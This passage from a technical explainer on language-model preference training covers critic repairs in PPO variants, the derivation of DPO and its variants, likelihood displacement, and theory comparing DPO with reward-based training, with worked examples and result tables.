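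Every method in the comparison trained on 64 responses per question, and VinePPO used its extra continuations only to estimate values. With models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, VinePPO outperformed PPO, RLOO and GRPO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Its iterations were generally slower, but it matched the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. These 2024 results support dropping the learned critic, but they contradict the claim that partial responses aren't worth modelling.

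### Repairing the critic

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated why the critic failed. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under standard PPO, responses got shorter almost immediately, and accuracy fell on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

They traced the collapse to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. Reward models tend to give unfinished text low scores, as in the summary that Huang and colleagues examined. A critic with this bias predicts a rising value as the response gets longer, so nearly every token looks like an improvement, and the earliest tokens accumulate the largest advantages. The policy then favours early tokens over later ones and stops writing long solutions.

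With λ = 0.95, the critic is also slow to correct itself, because at early positions it trains mostly on its own faulty predictions.

Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. Before reinforcement learning begins, it trains the critic on responses from a frozen policy, with the actual final reward as the target. During training it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a separate, lower λ for the policy's advantages. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the AIME results were:

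| Method | λ for the policy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | No critic | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

Performance dropped at λ = 1, the reverse of what Ahmadian and colleagues saw. Response length probably explains the difference, since noise that is tolerable over 60 tokens may not be tolerable over 8,000. At λ = 1, VC-PPO also scored below GRPO, so a critic used only as a baseline was worse than no critic. The critic's benefit came from using its predictions partway through the response.

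Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 project, kept a critic but computed advantages from the full final reward, according to *CVPO* (2026). *VAPO* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero's results as merely comparable to those of GRPO and DAPO.

VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO did not extend to every benchmark, though. At 16,000 tokens, it led GRPO by 48.8% to 38.9% on AIME 2024, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 48.8% to GRPO's 49.4%. Most of the training data was mathematical.

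VAPO, from the same group at ByteDance, built on VC-PPO and scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO and 5% for plain PPO. Removing one component at a time showed how much depended on the critic:

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| Without separate λ values | 33 |
| Without adapting λ to length | 45 |
| Without the higher upper clip limit | 46 |
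| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55 |

Three runs all peaked at 60 or 61, so the result isn't due to a lucky seed. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a ten-point lead amounts to three problems. VAPO also uses an extra loss, absent from DAPO, that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that loss, the lead shrinks to four points.

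VAPO sets λ to 1 − 1/(αl) for a response of l tokens, with α = 0.05. That gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. At any length, the last TD error reaches the first token with a weight of roughly e^(−1/α), or about two in a billion. VAPO therefore still depends almost entirely on the critic to evaluate early tokens, which helps explain why a badly initialized critic ruins the run.

### Larger models and single responses

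Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, use the same formula with α = 1.5, so about half of the last error reaches the first token and the critic's mistakes matter less. They also found that the usual data for pretraining the critic contains few correct long responses. Among responses longer than 24,000 tokens, only 5.0% from the starting policy were correct, compared with 61.8% late in training. A critic trained only on the early responses can learn that long answers are nearly always wrong. Shen and colleagues instead pretrain it on responses from policies of different strengths.

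The critic must then keep up with a changing policy, and *GRPO-λ* (2025) lists drift between the two as a weakness of value models. S3AC trains its critic at five times the policy's learning rate and for two passes over each batch, compared with one for the policy.

Compared with an updated GRPO, S3AC raised the average benchmark score from 76.4 to 80.5 on a 35-billion-parameter model and from 85.1 to 87.3 on a 397-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain at 35B came from using the critic to pick prompts of medium difficulty, since S3AC scored 79.0 with uniform sampling. The 397B run used only uniform sampling, so prompt selection can't explain its gain.

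The gap was wider when the policy wrote only one response per prompt. RLOO can't run in this setting because there are no other responses to average. REINFORCE++, a critic-free method from 2025, instead subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so an expected failure on a hard prompt gets the same advantage as a surprising failure on an easy one. With the 35B model, REINFORCE++ peaked at 70.4 and then declined as its responses grew longer and more random. S3AC reached 80.9 and kept most of its gains through 1,600 gradient steps.

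Small models gained less. With several responses per prompt, S3AC's lead was 0.6 points on one 1.5B model and 1.9 on another. With one response, the critic-free FlashREINFORCE beat S3AC on the second model by 30.4 to 29.8. Shen and colleagues didn't systematically test variation between random seeds, so differences this small may be due to chance. The experiments on VC-PPO, VAPO and S3AC also compared them with critic-free methods other than RLOO (GRPO, its variants or batch-baseline methods) and used rewards from answer checks. Their results therefore don't overturn Ahmadian and colleagues' findings on short responses scored by a reward model.

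## How do direct preference methods avoid reinforcement learning?

RLOO drops the critic but still needs a reward model and fresh samples, while DPO in its original form needs neither. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to write the reward in terms of the policy, so the loss that normally trains a reward model can train the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs.

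### A formula for the best policy

PPO and RLOO approach the best policy through many small updates, but for any given reward there is an exact formula for it. For one prompt, the KL-penalized objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Now define a second distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

It starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is a normalizing constant that makes the results sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

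r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

If we substitute this into J, the reference model cancels:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose the four responses A, B, C and D, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 1, are the only possible ones, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. With β = 0.1, it gives A more than 0.999.

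For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. The formula therefore isn't a practical way to generate text from π*.

### From the formula to a loss

DPO avoids this problem because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. In the example with β = 1, log(π*/π_ref) is 0.76 for A and −1.24 for C, and log Z(x) is 1.24. Adding log Z(x) to both recovers the original scores of 2 and 0, but the gap between A and C is 2 with or without it.

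The Bradley–Terry model uses only that gap, so β log Z(x) cancels. Writing y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one,

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(β log(π*(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π*(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)))

DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy being trained and maximizes the likelihood of the labels. The loss on one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)))

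This is the reward-model loss with r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call r̂ the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. Adding such a constant changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. A similar derivation works for rankings of more than two responses.

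The responses in the loss come from a dataset, so ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradient. The policy doesn't sample responses during training, so the method doesn't need the policy-gradient identity, a baseline or a critic.

DPO also handles the KL penalty differently. PPO and RLOO measure drift from the reference model on the policy's own responses throughout training, whereas β in DPO only scales the log-ratios of the responses in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that DPO therefore enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training, which makes overfitting easier.

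In the original procedure, the SFT model generates the responses and also serves as the reference model. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, and the model that generated those responses may not be available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference model.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

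∇L_DPO = −β σ(r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c)) [∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)]

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so the bracketed term raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor in front, β σ(r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c)), weights each pair's update. As in reward-model training, badly misranked pairs get the largest weight, here close to β, and pairs ranked correctly by a wide margin get almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting.

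Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5, the loss is about 0.474 and the weight is about 0.038.

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
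|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.062 |
| −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. The weight falls from 0.05 to 0.01 when the gap between the log-ratios reaches about 22. With β = 0.5, a gap of 4.4 would reduce the weight by the same proportion. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because the weight falls at a smaller gap.

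The margin measures change relative to the reference model, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the policy prefers the chosen response. Suppose the reference model made the rejected response about 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a log-probability gap of 8. If training narrows the gap to 3, the loss is the same 0.474, but the rejected response is still about 20 times as likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this failure and links it to the conditions under which DPO and reward-based training agree.

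### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so −5 and −10 give the same loss as +2 and −3. With −5 and −10, however, the chosen response is about 1/148 as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected response about 1/22,000 as likely. Since probabilities sum to 1, other responses must have gained what these two lost, and the pair contains no information about whether those responses are good.

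Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss improves while the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls. This is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. To prevent it, the paper proposes replacing the KL divergence with other measures of drift. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell when a 410-million-parameter Pythia model was trained on the HH dialogue data, and probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident in.

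The probability of the chosen response can fall even though the gradient pushes it up. This happens because all responses share the same parameters, so pushing one response down also pushes down others that resemble it.

A toy model shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a hidden state, which encodes the text so far, by a vector for that token. Suppose both are single numbers, and tokens with more negative meanings have larger numbers, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowers the hidden state, because "Never" has the larger number. If the hidden state falls by 0.5, the score of "Never" falls by 1, the score of "No" falls by 0.5 and the score of "Yes" rises by 0.5. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but also raises "Yes" relative to both. The update also changes the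 tokens' numbers in a way that favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The probability of the chosen token fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. These are averages over ten runs, measured at the largest drop during training:

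| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

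The shift in the third row is harmless, since a "yes" with different capitalization or spacing means the same thing. In the other three rows, tokens with a different or opposite meaning also gained probability. Earlier work attributed the effect to limited model capacity, long responses or large datasets, but a single prompt with one-token answers was enough to produce it here.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues found a more serious failure when they used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response; otherwise, a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct,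 with similar drops on held-out prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO therefore mostly lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, much as it lowered the probability of "Never" to favour "No", and compliant responses became more likely.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the model's hidden states over each response and compute the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

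CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

H_c and H_r are the sums for the chosen and rejected responses, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. In tests on 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the log-probability of the chosen responses always fell more in subsets with higher CHES scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

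In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Keeping more than about 15% of the pairs brought the drop back, so on this dataset the filter had to discard most of the pairs.

Displacement is often harmless, though. DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that the probability usually moves to responses of similar quality. Mathematics is probably riskier because few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point when reviewing reports that DPO harmed mathematical reasoning. The evidence from models that take images as input is mixed. In *ACPO* (2026), the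 chosen response's implicit reward rose and then fell to about +2, so the response was still more likely than under the reference model.

### DPO beside RLOO with two samples

When RLOO samples two responses per prompt, each one's baseline is the other's reward. Its gradient estimate becomes

½(R_1 − R_2) [∇log π(y_1|x) − ∇log π(y_2|x)]

If y_1 is the better response, the part in square brackets is the same as in DPO. Both methods push one log-probability up and the other down, but they weight the push differently. RLOO uses the measured gap in reward, while DPO uses the distance between the policy's implicit ranking and the label. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the weights are:

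| Pair | Score gap | RLOO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B over D | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The learning rate can make up for the overall difference in scale, but not for the differences between pairs. B and D are equally good, so RLOO makes no update for them. DPO still raises the probability of whichever one the labeller happened to choose relative to the other, as strongly as it does for A and C.

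The weights also change differently during training. RLOO's R includes the KL penalty, so R_1 − R_2 equals the score gap minus the implicit reward margin. Once the log-ratios for A and C reach +2 and −3, the margin is 0.5 and the RLOO weight is ½(2 − 0.5) = 0.75. The weight reaches zero when the margin equals the score gap of 2, and if the margin grows beyond that, RLOO reduces it.

DPO's gradient weight on a single pair never reaches zero, so its updates balance only if some labels favour the other response. If 88% of labellers prefer A to C, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 2, the average update is zero at a margin of 2, the same point as for RLOO. A pair with only one label has no opposing label to balance it.

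A developer who has scores as well as preference labels can make DPO account for how much better one response scored than the other. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small language model to score responses, then multiply each pair's DPO loss by 2σ(gap) − 1, where the gap is the difference between the two scores. This factor is about 0.76 for a gap of 2, about 0.46 for a gap of 1, and zero for a tie.

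A single RLOO update can shift probability to other responses just as a DPO update can, because the two updates have the same form. If a bad response becomes likely as a result, RLOO will probably sample it, score it and lower its probability. Offline DPO doesn't sample responses during training, so it can't correct the problem this way.

### What IPO, KTO and SimPO change

Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the push a stopping point. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). If labellers always prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry model fits this best with an infinite reward gap, and the KL penalty then has no effect. IPO maximizes the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed 1, minus a KL penalty with weight τ. The resulting loss is

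L_IPO = (log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)) − 1/(2τ))²

With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 meet it, so the loss is zero and training on that pair stops. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 also meet it. IPO therefore limits overfitting but doesn't prevent displacement, which Razin and colleagues also found with IPO. A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ), a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly.

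Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) does not need pairs. Each example is one response labelled good or bad, for instance by a user's thumbs-up. *KTO* (2024) borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO's reference point, z, is β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The loss is λ_good[1 − σ(r̂ − z)] for a good response and λ_bad[1 − σ(z − r̂)] for a bad one. The two λ weights can compensate for a dataset with many more labels of one kind. The gradient is small both for responses the policy already handles well and for those it gets badly wrong. This reduces the influence of mislabelled examples, but the policy may also learn less from hard ones. KTO matched or beat pairwise methods in the original experiments.

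Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_c|) log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) log π(y_r|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that SimPO was motivated by a mismatch in DPO, whose implicit reward can rank the chosen response first even when the policy is more likely to generate the rejected one. SimPO avoids this mismatch, apart from the adjustment for length, because its score comes from the policy's own probabilities. It averages over tokens because longer responses have lower total probability. A 200-token answer averaging −1 per token has a log-probability of −200, while a 50-token answer averaging −1.5 has −75, so the long answer scores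 higher only when the average is used. However, SimPO has no term that ties the policy to its starting point, and the average log-probabilities of both responses can fall as long as the gap between them grows.

### Online and iterative DPO

All of these losses can be used with responses generated during training. In online DPO, the current policy generates two or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and a reward model, a judge model or a person labels one as chosen and another as rejected. A gradient step on the DPO loss for those pairs updates the policy, which then generates the responses for the next batch.

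Iterative DPO does the same in rounds. The policy answers a large set of prompts, the labeller builds a preference dataset from the answers, and the developer trains the policy on it with ordinary DPO. The trained policy then writes the responses for the next round. The developer can keep the original reference model throughout, which limits total drift, or replace it with the latest policy at each round, which limits only the drift within a round. Lambert also describes D2PO, a variant in which a reward model labels new responses during training.

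Sampling responses from the current policy brings back part of the process that DPO was meant to avoid, and labelling them automatically usually brings back a scoring model too. Training still needs no critic or policy-gradient estimate, because each update treats its pairs as fixed data. The main expected benefit is that the labels cover responses the current policy produces, including any that became more likely through displacement.

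Fresh pairs can also make displacement more likely. A policy that already refuses most unsafe requests will often produce two refusals, and training on such pairs made the model comply more often in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. A later round may reject these compliant answers, but a developer can prevent some of them by sampling more responses per prompt and keeping only pairs that clearly differ.

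## In theory, when do the methods reach the same policy?

PPO and RLOO maximize the same objective J, so with the same reward model and the same β they have the same best policy, π*. Zeng and colleagues present both, along with plain REINFORCE and GRPO, as approximate ways to solve one problem. In practice, PPO and RLOO can produce different policies, for instance because errors in the critic bias PPO's gradient. An ideal run of either would reach π*, so the theoretical difference is between these reward-based methods and DPO.

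Reward-based training and DPO both reach the π* of the true reward under four conditions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The reward model can represent the true reward (up to a constant for each prompt), and the policy can represent π*.
- The data compare all the responses that matter, often enough to determine the reward gaps between them.
- Training finds the exact optimum of each loss.

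The reward model then learns the true differences in reward between responses, and reinforcement learning uses them to reach π*. DPO also reaches π* because its implicit reward learns the same differences, and π* is the only policy whose implicit reward has them.

The two routes can agree with each other under weaker conditions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that they give the same policy whenever the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, however small the dataset. Both losses are the same function of the reward gaps, so they have the same minimum, and reinforcement learning only converts the fitted reward back into the corresponding policy. With a reference model, the proof also assumes that the policy can represent the optimum. If several rewards fit the data equally well, the two routes may still learn different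 ones.

This agreement doesn't depend on Bradley–Terry being true. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three labellers, who rank three responses from best to worst as Z, X, Y; Y, Z, X; and X, Y, Z. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. Reward-based training and DPO would then both leave the reference model unchanged, even though the resulting policy reflects none of the labellers' rankings.

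### Responses missing from the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO can go wrong in more ways than PPO. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the policies PPO can reach, using a reward model fitted to the data, are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. The formula for π* implies that every policy in the first set is also in the second. If we convert any best-fitting reward into its optimal policy, the policy's DPO loss equals the reward's reward-model loss, so the policy also minimizes the DPO loss.

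For the other half, they use an example with three possible responses and a single preference pair:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the chosen response probability a and the rejected one probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero when b is zero, for any positive a. DPO can therefore assign probability 0.9 to a response that no labeller has seen, and Zeng and colleagues point out that other splits between the chosen and unseen responses give the same loss. PPO can't do this when the unseen response has zero probability under the reference policy, because π* multiplies that probability by some factor.

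The example depends on that exact zero, which an ordinary language model never produces, since its softmax layer gives every token some probability. Suppose the reference model gives the unseen response 0.001 and the other two 0.4995 each. With β = 0.1, PPO could also reach the policy that gives the chosen response 0.1 and the unseen one 0.9, if the reward model scored the unseen response about 0.84 above the chosen one. The single pair contains no information about the unseen response, so that score doesn't worsen the reward model's fit to the data. More generally, if the reference model gives every response some probability and neither the policy nor the reward model is restricted, every DPO solution corresponds to a reward that fits equally well. PPO and DPO then have the same set of solutions, so PPO's is no longer a proper subset of DPO's.

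A weaker version of the argument still holds. In reward-based training, the reward model scores the unseen response, and the KL penalty discourages raising the probability of a response that is unlikely under the reference model. If the reward model scores the unseen and chosen responses equally, the unseen one ends up with a probability of about 0.2%. The DPO loss has no term for the unseen response, so its probability depends on how the network generalizes. PPO's protection is limited, though, because a reward model error of 0.84 is not unusual, and the error needed to overcome it shrinks in proportion to β.

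Xu and colleagues also tested this with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. Their preference data covered only some of the pairs. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses outside the data, and DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept the probability of the highlighted responses low and learned the best policy. The reference probability of 0.11 was well above zero, so the result supports the weaker version, though only in a toy setting.

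Researchers formalize the condition on the data as coverage. Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the data collection process produces response y to prompt x. Raheja and Pochhi define global coverage as a limit, holding for every possible policy π, on the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) averaged over the policy's own responses. Partial coverage requires the limit to hold only for the best policy. If a response makes up 1% of the data for a prompt, a policy that always gives that response has a ratio of 100. If the response can't appear in the data, the ratio is infinite, so global coverage requires every response to have some chance of appearing.

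Raheja and Pochhi summarize a 2024 theorem by Song and colleagues, under which DPO needs global coverage while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. They explain that online methods can generate good responses that are missing from the data. However, a reward model trained on the same data scores those responses, so generating them helps only if the scores are correct.

### A reference model that favours the rejected response

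Yang and colleagues propose a further condition. They write δ for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and Δr for the true reward gap. For the best policy,

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β

They argue that DPO and reward-based training are equivalent if and only if δ* is positive for every pair, meaning that π* makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. For example, δ* is −3 when δ_ref = −8, Δr = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

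With enough labels that follow Bradley–Terry, and a policy that can fit them, the DPO loss is lowest where β(δ − δ_ref) = Δr, which also gives δ = −3. The methods therefore share an optimum here, contrary to the claim that they diverge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reward-based training also ends up favouring the rejected response in this case, and they call that the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Their condition determines only whether the shared optimum ranks the pair as people do.

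They also argue that DPO can get stuck before it corrects the ranking, because its gradient weakens as δ rises. The effect is mild in this example. Leaving out the constant β, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.31 when the policy makes the two responses equally likely. The weight would vanish only with a much larger initial gap or a larger β.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimization, adds constraints to the objective so that its optimum puts the chosen response first. A smaller β can have the same effect. In the example, halving β to 0.05 would raise δ* from −3 to +2 for both DPO and reward-based training.

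### When a model can't represent the right answer

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examined what happens when one or both models are too limited. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect optimization, so that any difference comes from what the models can represent. They measured each policy by J, calculated with the true reward:

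| | Policy can represent π* | Policy can't represent π* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Tie | Reward-based training is at least as good |
| Reward model can't represent the true reward | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

A small example shows that the gaps can be real. Two good responses, G and H, have a reward of 1, and a bad response, W, has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. With β = 0.1, the best unrestricted policy splits almost all its probability between G and H and reaches J = 0.96.

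If the policy is now restricted so that the log-probability of W is always the average of those of G and H, it can make W unlikely only by favouring either G or H and making the other unlikely. Reward-based training does this and reaches J ≈ 0.89, while DPO stays at the reference model, where J ≈ 0.67. DPO's comparisons of G with W push the policy towards G, but its comparisons of H with W push equally hard towards H, so the two cancel. Changing β or the size of the reward makes no difference. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail in the same way, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its updates closer to those of reward-based training.

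This result depends partly on the assumption of perfect optimization. Reward-based training also has an average gradient of zero at the reference model, because G and H are equally good, so it needs sampling noise to start favoring one over the other.

If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, the result reverses. A reward model that must score W halfway between G and H fits the comparisons best by giving all three the same score. Reinforcement learning with these equal scores leaves the policy at 0.67, while DPO, with an unrestricted policy, reaches 0.96.

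When the reward model and the policy are both too limited, the outcome depends on whether the reward model or DPO's implicit reward is closer to the true reward on the responses that matter. If both can express the same rewards, offline DPO and reward-based training perform equally well, as in Swamy and colleagues' proof. Online DPO can then beat both, because it fits its implicit reward to the current policy's responses, while the reward model no longer changes.

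Shi and colleagues checked these cases with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, using prompts from a safety dataset and three random seeds. An existing harmlessness model served as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. They compared reward-based training with online DPO:

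| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Fully trained | Reward-based training gains an advantage as the reward scale grows |
| True reward | Half frozen | Reward-based training wins |
| Weakened | Fully trained | Online DPO wins |
| Weakened | Half frozen | Online DPO wins |

The first row is consistent with the tie, which concerns only the final optimum, because online DPO takes a different path to that optimum. Its updates compare win probabilities, while reinforcement learning compares rewards directly. Reward gaps of 4 and 8 correspond to win probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97%, so online DPO gets little signal to distinguish them. Multiplying the rewards by 4 makes such large gaps more common.

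The results with a weakened reward model need some caution. Shi and colleagues define online DPO as using labels that follow the true preference probabilities, so it receives correct feedback on new responses while the other method relies on a deliberately poor reward model. A developer who could obtain such labels could also use them to improve the reward model. In ordinary online DPO, a learned reward model often supplies the labels, and its errors would affect both methods.

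### Sparse rewards and limited data

Even if the reward model and the policy can both represent the right answer, one may need more data than the other to learn it. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy generates one token at a time, so its probability for each token must reflect how good the continuations are likely to be.

Suppose β = 1 and the reward depends only on the second token of a two-token response. After one opening token, the reference model's second token earns a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. After another, it always earns 1. Both openings have an average reward of 1, but an opening's value under π* is the logarithm of the average of exp(r), which is about 1.43 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy must learn this difference even though the opening token doesn't directly affect the reward.

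This matters a great deal in a two-token task that Shi and colleagues built. The dataset contains n preference pairs, and d features describe the first token. Only k of these features affect the reward (k measures sparsity, not the number of sampled responses). The value of the continuations can still depend on all d features, which makes the policy more complex than the reward.

They measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward gap between the two responses of a pair. The table shows how the error scales, ignoring constant factors, and gives values for d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 1,000,000:

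| Method | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning limited to k features | At most k log d / n | 0.00007 |
| Reward learning with a penalty on large weights | At most √(k log d / n) | 0.0083 |
| DPO | d/n | 0.001 |

The first method has about a fourteenth of DPO's error. The d/n figure is also a lower bound for DPO, meaning no way of estimating the policy from the same pairs can improve on that order. The proof of this bound requires n to be at least of order d², so the example uses a million pairs.

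The theorem gives only limited support for reward models in practice. Finding the best 10 of 1,000 features by brute force means searching about 10²³ combinations. The penalized method is fast to compute, but its guarantee is worse than d/n in the example and wherever n is large enough for DPO's lower bound to apply. It may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove that. Developers normally use neither method to train reward models.

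The size of the advantage also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At 5%, k would be 50 in the example, and the first method's advantage would fall from about 14 times to about 3 times.

Their experiment with real preference data is closer to normal practice. They trained DPO and a reward model from the same GPT-2 Large checkpoint, on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for overall quality or safety. For both kinds of label, the reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. This supports the general claim that rewards are easier to learn, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason.

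### When judging is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues offer a broader explanation, which they call the generation–verification gap. It is easier to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to find the route, which requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If good summaries or answers are similarly easier to recognize than to write, a reward model can learn the task from fewer comparisons than a policy can.

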